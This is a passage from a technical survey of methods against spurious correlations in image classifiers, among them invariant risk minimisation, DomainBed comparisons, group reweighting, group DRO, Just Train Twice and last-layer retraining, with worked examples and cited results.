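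Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, generate new images instead of editing old ones. Their method groups each class's images by appearance, teaches the image generator Stable Diffusion to imitate each group and produces more examples of the rare ones. On Waterbirds, the added images raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%. The ordinary network's score varied by about 4 points between runs, so this gain is uncertain, but CelebA and a third dataset improved by similar amounts. Adding the same number of generic bird pictures lowered the Waterbirds score to 70.5%. (The full method, which also retrains the network's last layer on generated images, reached 89.5%.)

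Generated examples seem especially useful when real exceptions to the correlation are scarce. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) found that its method's performance stayed fairly stable as the spurious correlation grew stronger, while retraining only the last layer on existing images did much worse. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), researchers created a link between pleural effusion and sex in a set of chest X-rays, trained image generators on the biased set, and used them to rebalance it. This improved a classifier's performance on unbiased scans.

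A generator can also reproduce the correlation it is supposed to break. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some fast methods change a person's gender along with their hair colour. If hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious cue, an image from one majority group becomes an image from the other.

Generated images may also contain artefacts that become a new cue. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn these artefacts instead of the features of a tumour. The risk is greatest when all the images that break the correlation are synthetic. Suppose every real cow stands on grass and every generated cow on sand, with the reverse for camels. The background alone then doesn't predict the label, but the background and the artefacts together determine it. A network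 could learn to associate grass with cows and sand with camels in real photographs, and the reverse in generated ones. It would then classify a real cow on sand as a camel.

Kaushik and colleagues considered a similar problem with their rewritten reviews, which BERT could distinguish from the originals 77.3% of the time. An engineer can reduce the risk by passing the majority examples through the same generator. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) suggests recording where the program places the object in each synthetic image and using that location during training to discourage the network from relying on other parts of the image.

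### When an edit damages the core feature

An edit that changes the animal but keeps the old label teaches the network something false. Suppose the animal matches the label in 99% of the photographs and there are two cues, each right 95% of the time. The edits randomise only one of them, and a fraction δ of the edits accidentally swaps the animal. The animal then matches the label in

0.99 · (1 − δ) + 0.01 · δ

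of the training examples. This falls to 95% when δ is about 4%, at which point the untouched cue is as reliable as the animal. If the edits randomise both cues, neither can compete, and the animal remains informative until half of the edits are wrong. Alavi proves the general version of this result for a linear model.

Alavi's experiment with photographs of birds produced the same pattern. The cues were the background and a watermark, and the faulty edits pasted in a bird of the other class. When training varied only the background, making 5% of the edits faulty lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When training varied both cues, making 10% of the edits faulty lowered worst-group accuracy from 98.2% to 85.9%. In another experiment, with small pictures of cats and dogs, accuracy fell gradually, without the sharp threshold the theory predicts.

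### One shortcut replaces another

Engineers can vary only the cues that someone has noticed. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Varying the watermark during training reduced a similar drop from 25.4 points to 5.8, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

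Countering one cue can also make another more harmful, as deleting packet fields did. In Alavi's bird experiment, varying the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Varying the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Either change still raised accuracy on the worst group, which was 66.5% with ordinary training. When the cat and dog pictures had eight artificial cues, varying four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

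The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues report that training with repainted images or swapped backgrounds increased reliance on the watermark. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points without this training and by 36 points with either kind. But the test set contains only 50 cartons, so the difference is three images. The watermark also lowered accuracy across all classes, and the size of that drop hardly changed.

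*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual test, accuracy on data without the known shortcut, does not show whether the network now uses meaningful features or another shortcut.

If all the cues are known, Li and colleagues suggest training a separate final layer for each kind of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image contains, and that estimate determines how much weight each layer's output gets. In UrbanCars, the background and a nearby object both predict the type of car. When both were misleading, accuracy fell by 69.2 points with ordinary training and by 5.9 points with their method.

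### Why cropping can make things worse

Image recognition networks usually train on randomly cropped and flipped photographs. Flipping a photograph of a cow on grass keeps the grass in the picture, so grass appears with the label "cow" as often as before. A crop can even remove the cow's outline and leave only hide or grass, still labeled "cow".

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) measured how cropping affects a network's reliance on texture. A ResNet-50 trained on random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the image, classified images by shape rather than texture 19.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% when trained on centre crops. Random crops still gave better accuracy on ordinary photographs (76.6% compared with 70.7%), so an engineer who looked only at that score would choose them.

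Other generic augmentations help because they happen to disturb the cue. Colour distortion, blur and noise each made the network rely more on shape. Combining stronger versions of all three with larger crops and longer training raised the share of choices based on shape to 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 71.1%.

CutMix, another common technique, pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Li and colleagues found that on UrbanCars it increased the accuracy drop caused by a misleading background from 15.3 to 45.0 points. A likely reason is that a patch can contain only background and still contribute its image's label.

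## Invariance training across environments

Invariance training is a way to find relations between features and labels that stay the same across several environments, such as hospitals, networks or months. A relation that varies among the environments a developer already has will probably vary again in a new one. The developer has to record where each example came from but doesn't have to identify the cue, whereas data augmentation works only on cues that a person or a program has noticed.

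### Environments as a training signal

Developers usually pool and shuffle their data, which discards the record of where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical set of cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. Pooling the photographs preserves the strong link between cows and grass but hides the fact that its strength varies between the countries.

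The idea comes from causal inference. Arjovsky and colleagues analyse a pair of equations that could describe a farm, where rainfall X₁ affects the harvest Y and the harvest affects sales X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of the harvest from both measurements is

X₁ / (σ² + 1) + σ² · X₂ / (σ² + 1).

The weight on sales is 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20. The best rule based on rainfall alone, Y = X₁, is the same in both environments. It is less accurate in each than the rules that also use sales, but it keeps working if an export ban changes how sales depend on the harvest.

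Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this property to search for causes. Given data from several experimental settings, they collect all the models whose predictions are equally accurate in every setting. The causal model is among them with high probability. This works for variables such as rainfall, but a single pixel doesn't cause anything to be a cow. A network first has to learn features for which the question makes sense. (ShortcutCatcher also relies on a second environment, but to choose which packet fields to delete.)

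### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues call their method invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The aim is to find a representation for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the problem is to minimise

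Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), on condition that w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment e.

If the representation includes grass, the best classifier for one country gives grass more weight than the best classifier for the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. A single classifier can be optimal in both if the representation includes only the animal's shape. For the usual loss functions, the condition that one classifier be optimal in every environment means that examples with the same features have the same average label in each.

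This problem is hard to solve, because checking the condition requires finding the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, which minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the whole network, which outputs the final score. The first term is the ordinary loss in each environment. In the second, w is a dummy classifier, a single number fixed at 1 that multiplies the score. The derivative measures how the loss in an environment would change if w increased slightly. If it is negative, larger scores, and so more confident predictions, would lower the loss there, and if it is positive, smaller scores would. If it is zero in every environment, changing the multiplier would not lower the loss in any of them.

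Squaring the derivative penalises positive and negative values equally, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method is the same as ERM. The dummy classifier w has to stay fixed because the network could otherwise shrink its features and enlarge w in proportion, which would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, which they made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, and then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

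In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so colour is more often right when the two disagree. Colour is a shortcut here, like the background in the photographs of cows and camels. A model that always follows colour is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate on the test.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two values, one for shape and one for colour, each either +1 or −1. The label is also +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. This makes it possible to work out what the penalty does. Suppose a model predicts c times the colour value. In an environment where colour is right with probability p, the derivative is

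c · (c − (2p − 1)).

It is zero at c = 0.8 in the first training environment and at c = 0.6 in the second. The best compromise, 0.7, is too cautious for the first and too confident for the second. For a model that uses only shape, the best value is 0.5 in both. The table also includes the model ERM would choose, which combines the two features but follows colour when they disagree.

| Model | Loss, colour right 90% | Loss, colour right 80% | Loss on test, colour right 10% | Derivatives in training |
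|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.185 | 0.325 | 1.305 | −0.070 and +0.070 |
| Colour and shape (ERM) | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 | −0.042 and +0.042 |
| Shape only | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 and 0 |

The total training loss is 0.436 for the ERM model and 0.750 for the shape model. The squared derivatives of the ERM model add up to only 0.0036, so λ has to exceed about 87 for the shape model to have the lower IRMv1 objective.

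Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments with real networks gave the following accuracies, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about 6 points of the network that received no colour information, but this result depended heavily on tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), which introduced a related method, the settings came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,000 that took effect after 190 training steps. Kamath and colleagues point out that the search selected settings by their accuracy in the test environment, which a developer with no data from that environment couldn't do.

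The λ required also grows quickly as the shortcut becomes more reliable. In the simplified problem, the shape model beats the colour-only model once λ exceeds about 24. If colour were right 99% and 98% of the time in the two training environments, λ would have to exceed about 3,700, because colour's reliability would differ so little between them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can perform much worse when the spurious correlation is very strong.

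### Shortcuts that the penalty allows

A model that always outputs zero incurs no penalty, because rescaling zero doesn't change it. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a developer's attempt to reproduce the Coloured MNIST experiment, in which too large a penalty made the network give every image the same output and accuracy stayed at 50%.

Kamath and colleagues found a less obvious problem with IRMv1. It checks only one derivative per environment, so errors on different kinds of example can cancel, whereas the original IRM condition compares environments separately for each value of the features. In their counterexample, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The last row of the table shows the model that IRMv1 approaches as λ becomes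 very large.

| Model | Loss, colour right 80% | Loss, colour right 75% | Loss on test, colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

When shape and colour agree in the first environment, the average label is 0.946 in the direction they indicate, but the IRMv1 model predicts 0.956. When they disagree, the average is 0.385 in the direction of the shape, and the model predicts 0.294. Its predictions are slightly too strong when the two agree and too weak when they disagree, so changing a single multiplier can't improve both. These errors cancel in the second environment too, so the model passes the test while relying on colour more than the ERM model does. Adding environments doesn't help if colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in all of them.

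This counterexample is less damaging than it looks from the losses, because the three models' predictions differ only in confidence. All three follow shape whenever the features disagree, so they give the same answers and are right 90% of the time in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a version of Coloured MNIST with these percentages, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

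A cue that identifies the environment may be a more serious problem in practice. Suppose a developer treats Mount Sinai and the NIH, the two sources of Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, as environments. A network could recognise the hospital and output its pneumonia rate, a rule that would be useless at a third hospital. Within each hospital, the prediction is the same for every scan and already equals the pneumonia rate, so no multiplier would improve it and the penalty is zero. The original IRM condition doesn't exclude this rule either, because it only compares features that occur in more than one environment.

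The same problem is extreme when positive and negative COVID-19 scans come from separate collections. If each collection is an environment, a network can label every scan correctly by recognising which collection it came from. Kamath and colleagues cite an earlier argument that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the inputs from different environments overlap substantially.

Random sampling also causes difficulty. In an example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the percentages by at most half a point, as might happen in a finite sample. The only model that then satisfied the linear condition exactly was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate λ tolerates such differences, but they knew of no principled way to choose λ.

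### How many environments are enough

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model with some core features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. They showed that if the input is a linear mixture of these features and the model is also linear, IRM needs more than d environments to avoid relying on the environmental features, even with unlimited data from each environment. With d or fewer, it generally selects a model that uses them.

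Several unstable cues can add up to one that looks stable. Suppose two cues have equal random noise. Their average values for the positive class are 1 and 2 in the first environment, and 2 and 1 in the second. The signs are reversed for the negative class. Each cue varies in strength, but their sum averages 3 for the positive class in both environments, and the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. IRM therefore doesn't penalize using the sum, and using it improves accuracy. In a third environment where the averages are 1 and 1, the sum would average 2, showing that it isn't stable either.

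Coloured MNIST has one spurious cue and two training environments, so it meets the requirement. Real photographs probably contain far more cues than a developer has environments. PACS, a standard dataset for this kind of research, has four environments: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.

Kamath and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about the original IRM condition, showing that almost any two environments are enough to identify the invariant models if the inputs take only finitely many values and the environments change regularly enough. But this result assumes exact knowledge of each environment. With a finite sample, it may be impossible to tell a truly invariant feature from a combination that is only nearly balanced.

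For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that the penalty fails to rule out. It uses only the core features inside a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment, and behaves like the ERM model everywhere else. With many environmental features, nearly all the training data fall inside these balls, so the penalty is close to zero. If a test environment is far enough away that almost all its data fall outside the balls, and it reverses the correlations strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on nearly every example.

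The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores very well on the IRM objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network that tends to learn simple functions might never learn such an artificial rule. Still, a low penalty does not guarantee good performance far from the training data, where a developer would most want IRM to help. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM already works reasonably well near the training data.

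### Equal losses and matching features

Another method, risk extrapolation (REx), penalises the variance of the loss across environments. In the simplified version of Coloured MNIST, the ERM model has losses of 0.167 and 0.269, while the shape model has a loss of 0.375 in both environments, so the shape model does better when the penalty is large. But if one hospital's labels contain more mistakes than another's, even the ideal model will have a higher loss there, and the penalty could push the network away from that model. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their objections to IRM also apply to REx and several similar methods.

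A second family of methods is designed to make the features from different environments similar. CORAL matches their averages and covariances. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second network to predict the environment from the features, while the first network learns features that make this prediction fail. Unlike IRM, this would discourage a network from learning features that identify the hospital.

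However, matching feature distributions can remove useful information. Pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's scans than in the NIH's, so features with the same distribution at both hospitals couldn't predict it well. A variant of DANN avoids this problem by comparing only examples with the same label. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this variant can also fail, for example if some digits are more common in one environment than in another.

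Matching doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut, either. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that these methods often align spurious attributes, such as backgrounds, instead of the core features. In its tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST, some methods that also use unlabelled examples from the new environment did worse than ERM.

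### DomainBed

Domain generalisation is the general problem of predicting well in an unseen environment. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for it, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, compared nine of these methods under identical conditions (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out one environment for testing and trained on the others. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

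They also varied how they chose each method's settings. One procedure picked the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. Another used images from the test environment, which shows what a method could achieve with ideal tuning but isn't a fair benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the methods.

| Method | Seven datasets, tuned on training environments | Seven datasets, tuned on test environment | Reversed colours, tuned on training environments | Reversed colours, tuned on test environment |
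|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 10.1 | 65.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 10.1 | 29.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 68.2 | 10.0 | 29.3 |

When methods were tuned on the training environments, none beat ERM's average by more than a fraction of a point. ERM also outperformed the best previously published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect ERM did so because they used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and more careful tuning. They don't dismiss the other methods, since some might improve with the same techniques.

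On the Coloured MNIST test with reversed colours, IRM scored 65.2% when its hyperparameters were chosen using the test environment but 10.1% when they were chosen using the training environments. In the training environments, a model that uses colour is more accurate than one that uses shape, so choosing hyperparameters by accuracy there rejects the ones that make IRM work. A random test split hides a shortcut in the same way, because the shortcut also predicts the labels in the test data.

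Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried leaving out one training environment at a time and choosing the settings that worked best on the one left out. IRM still scored 10.0% on the reversed colours. With only two training environments, leaving one out gives IRM a single environment to train on and nothing to compare it with. Colour also predicts the label well in the environment left out, so the procedure would probably select settings that make the model rely on colour.

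IRM's apparent lead over ERM with ideal tuning, 69.2% to 68.9%, comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%. The environments in those datasets differ mainly in image style or viewpoint, and a picture of a dog has the label "dog" in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted that ERM would often do well on such tasks, because people label the images in much the same way everywhere. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that IRM doesn't help with changes of style, but only one of its datasets, Coloured MNIST, directly tests IRM on a correlation that reverses.

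### Fairer tests and newer methods

In recent comparisons, IRM still performs about the same as ERM. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) kept the pre-trained part of the network fixed, so that any difference would come from the training objective. IRM and ERM both scored 62.2% on PACS, and they were within half a point of each other on VLCS and OfficeHome, two other DomainBed datasets. The paper's own method improved on existing ones by about 2 to 4 points.

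*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports the following PACS scores for networks that were not restricted in this way.

| Method | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| IRM | 81.1% |
| CORAL | 83.5% |
| ERM | 83.8% |
| Fishr | 85.5% |
| The paper's own method | 86.0% |
| GMoE, the best method | 87.3% |

These gains look less impressive beside the original DomainBed study, in which ERM scored 85.7% on the same dataset. The strength of the baseline still matters a great deal. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls ERM's success on pooled data a persistent puzzle and quotes a study in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed.

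One explanation is that most benchmarks don't contain harmful shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) notes that models with higher accuracy in the training environments usually have higher accuracy in new ones too. If the models relied on correlations that reversed in the new environments, higher training accuracy should often come with lower accuracy there. The paper argues that many popular datasets lack such reversals and so can't measure the robustness that researchers use them to measure.

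A benchmark's average score may also hide shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of similar examples in widely used test sets where the usual pattern breaks down. Because they searched specifically for such groups, the result doesn't show how often a deployed model would meet them. But it means that ERM's good average on these benchmarks is poor evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

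Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that large web datasets cover so many styles that they may already include the supposedly new environment. For example, a model trained on millions of sketches isn't generalising to a new style when it classifies a sketch.

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) introduces the domain shattering dimension, which determines how many environments a learner needs to find a rule that works reasonably well across a family of environments. It is closely related to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. The result seems more encouraging than Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorems, but it assumes that the developer's environments are a random sample from the family. That assumption fails if, for example, the environments are three hospitals that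 agreed to share their data and the family is all hospitals.

Many datasets don't record environments. Some methods try to infer them by grouping similar examples, but *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) notes that the groups may not match the real environments. Splitting a dataset at random doesn't help, because both halves contain the same correlations, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations.

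*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) applies IRM to correcting individual facts in models that process text and images. *FML-bench* (2026) tests whether AI research agents can improve on ERM on DomainBed's version of Coloured MNIST. For encrypted traffic, the obvious environments are different networks and months. IRM could reject a server address only if some sites changed servers between the training environments. Otherwise, the addresses would look as invariant as any core feature.

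## Reweighting rare examples and retraining the last layer

Invariant risk minimisation finds unstable cues by comparing environments. A developer who already knows the cue and has recorded it for every example can simply give more weight to the minority group. Related methods look for the minority examples without cue labels, or retrain only the last layer of a trained network.

### The Waterbirds test

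Researchers usually compare these methods on the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Bird type and background define four groups. The table lists the accuracies of an ordinary ERM network that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained for *Just Train Twice*.

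| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four figures, 72.6%. The average, weighted by each group's share of the training data, is 97.3%.

The test set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water, so it has enough minority images to measure accuracy reliably. The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the length of training, has the same balance. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a developer would normally split off part of the skewed training data for validation, which would make these settings harder to choose.

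### Balancing the groups

The simplest remedy is to make all four groups count equally. Subsampling discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often. If L_g is the average loss in group g, this minimises

(1/4) · Σ_g L_g.

Each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. With either method the background no longer predicts the label, but both need a group label for every training image. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% with subsampling and 87.6% with reweighting. The 224 images left after subsampling are enough partly because the network had already trained on ImageNet.

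The two methods differ more when a network can fit every training image. The loss is close to zero in every group, so multiplying it by 62 makes little difference. Subsampling still helps because it removes most of the examples on which the shortcut works. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularised models, worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 points for subsampling. In Sagawa and colleagues' study of network size, large networks did badly on CelebA's worst group with reweighting, but one trained on a balanced subsample misclassified only 15.1% of that group.

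### Minimising the worst group's loss

Equal weights are not ideal if some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training. It minimises

max_g L_g,

the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
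2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
3. Multiply that group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network with a step proportional to the group's weight, and return to step 2.

With η = 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22, and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. If the losses stayed the same, then after ten draws from each group, the group with the higher loss would have nearly seven times the weight of the other.

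This did not work well with standard training settings. The network fitted every training image, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce. Worst-group test accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where ERM scored the same. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every image, raised these scores to 84.6% and 86.7%. The same penalty lowered ERM's score on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image lowers its average loss most by fitting the common groups.

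Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the network has to fit the smaller group more closely. The score rose to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings gave the published result of 91.4%.

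Group DRO's advantage over balancing is clearest on the inference dataset MultiNLI, where the cue is a negation word in the hypothesis. Worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ERM, 64.8% with equal weights and 77.7% with group DRO. Only about 7% of the training examples contain such a word. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar gap and suspect that balancing is too drastic for a cue that affects so few examples. Subsampling would discard about 96% of the dataset.

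### Training twice

Recording the group of every training example is expensive. Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to find the minority examples from a network's mistakes. Liu and colleagues first train an ordinary network for a limited time and collect the training examples it misclassifies, the error set E. They then train a new network from the start, counting each example in E λ times:

λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} ℓᵢ.

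The training images need no group labels, but the researchers used labelled validation images to choose λ and the length of the first stage. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7%.

JTT assumes that the network learns the shortcut first and so makes its early mistakes on examples where the shortcut is wrong. On Waterbirds, the error set did contain 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but Liu and colleagues' figures imply that just over half of its roughly 257 images were waterbirds on water, a majority group. The first network misclassified these too because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data. With λ = 50, the background would still match the bird in about 66% of the reweighted data.

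Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit comes from balancing the two classes. Replacing every image in the error set with another from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy (86%), which suggests that the mix of groups matters more than the particular images.

On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data) but worse with much shorter or longer training. A network that trains for too long memorises the exceptions, so they drop out of the error set. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, and JTT improved on ERM by less than five points.

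Wrong labels also cause trouble. The first network will probably misclassify a landbird on land that someone has labelled as a waterbird, and JTT will then repeat the wrong label λ times. (*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) proposes a reweighting method for this combination of problems.)

If the shortcut has no exceptions, there are no minority examples to find. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) tested a version of Waterbirds in which every training background matches the bird. Learning from Failure, a method similar to JTT that trains its two networks side by side, scored 61.5%, compared with 79.1% on the usual version. It still beat ERM, which scored 46.4%, perhaps because some backgrounds are less recognisable than others. In network traffic, the TCP sequence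 number is a shortcut with almost no exceptions under a per-packet split, so reweighting packets would do little to stop a model from using it.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. A network may therefore have learned to recognise the bird but still classify by the background, because the last layer gives the background more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for an ERM network, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any minority examples.

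Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset in which all the groups are the same size.

If φ(x) is the list of features for image x and the label y is +1 or −1, the third step finds the weights w that minimise

(1/m) · Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·φ(xᵢ))) + λ‖w‖₁,

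where m is the number of balanced examples. The last term penalises the total size of the weights and encourages the model to drop features it doesn't need. Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced examples from the validation set, repeated the step on ten random subsets and averaged the weights. DFR therefore needs group labels for this small set but not for the training data. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%.

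DFR works only if the earlier layers already represent the core feature. On Waterbirds, much of that representation may have come from pre-training on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten zero or one next to a more complex image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of examples, a new last layer could recover the complex feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the complex feature was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. That failure fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that a nearly perfect shortcut can keep a network from learning the core feature.

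Even when the earlier layers represent the core feature, they may represent it too weakly. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted photographs raised its share of choices based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them had achieved 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

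*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported that retraining the last layer could help greatly even when the new data contained few examples from the worst group. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining was no better than ERM when the new data had the same mix of groups as the training data. They concluded that the earlier gains came mainly from a better balance of groups, which some methods create indirectly. On CelebA, for example, making the two hair colours equally common raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%.

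In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) combine the ideas behind JTT and DFR to achieve a similar effect without group labels. They retrain the last layer with each example weighted in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the first network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95.

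### How much of the improvement comes from tuning

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table compares their results on Waterbirds with those from the other papers.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Result in other papers | Result with equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nowhere, or tuning only | 63.7–74.9% | 85.5% |
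| Reweighting | Training and tuning | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Subsampling | Training and tuning | – | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 87.1% |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| DFR | Small balanced set | 92.9% | – |

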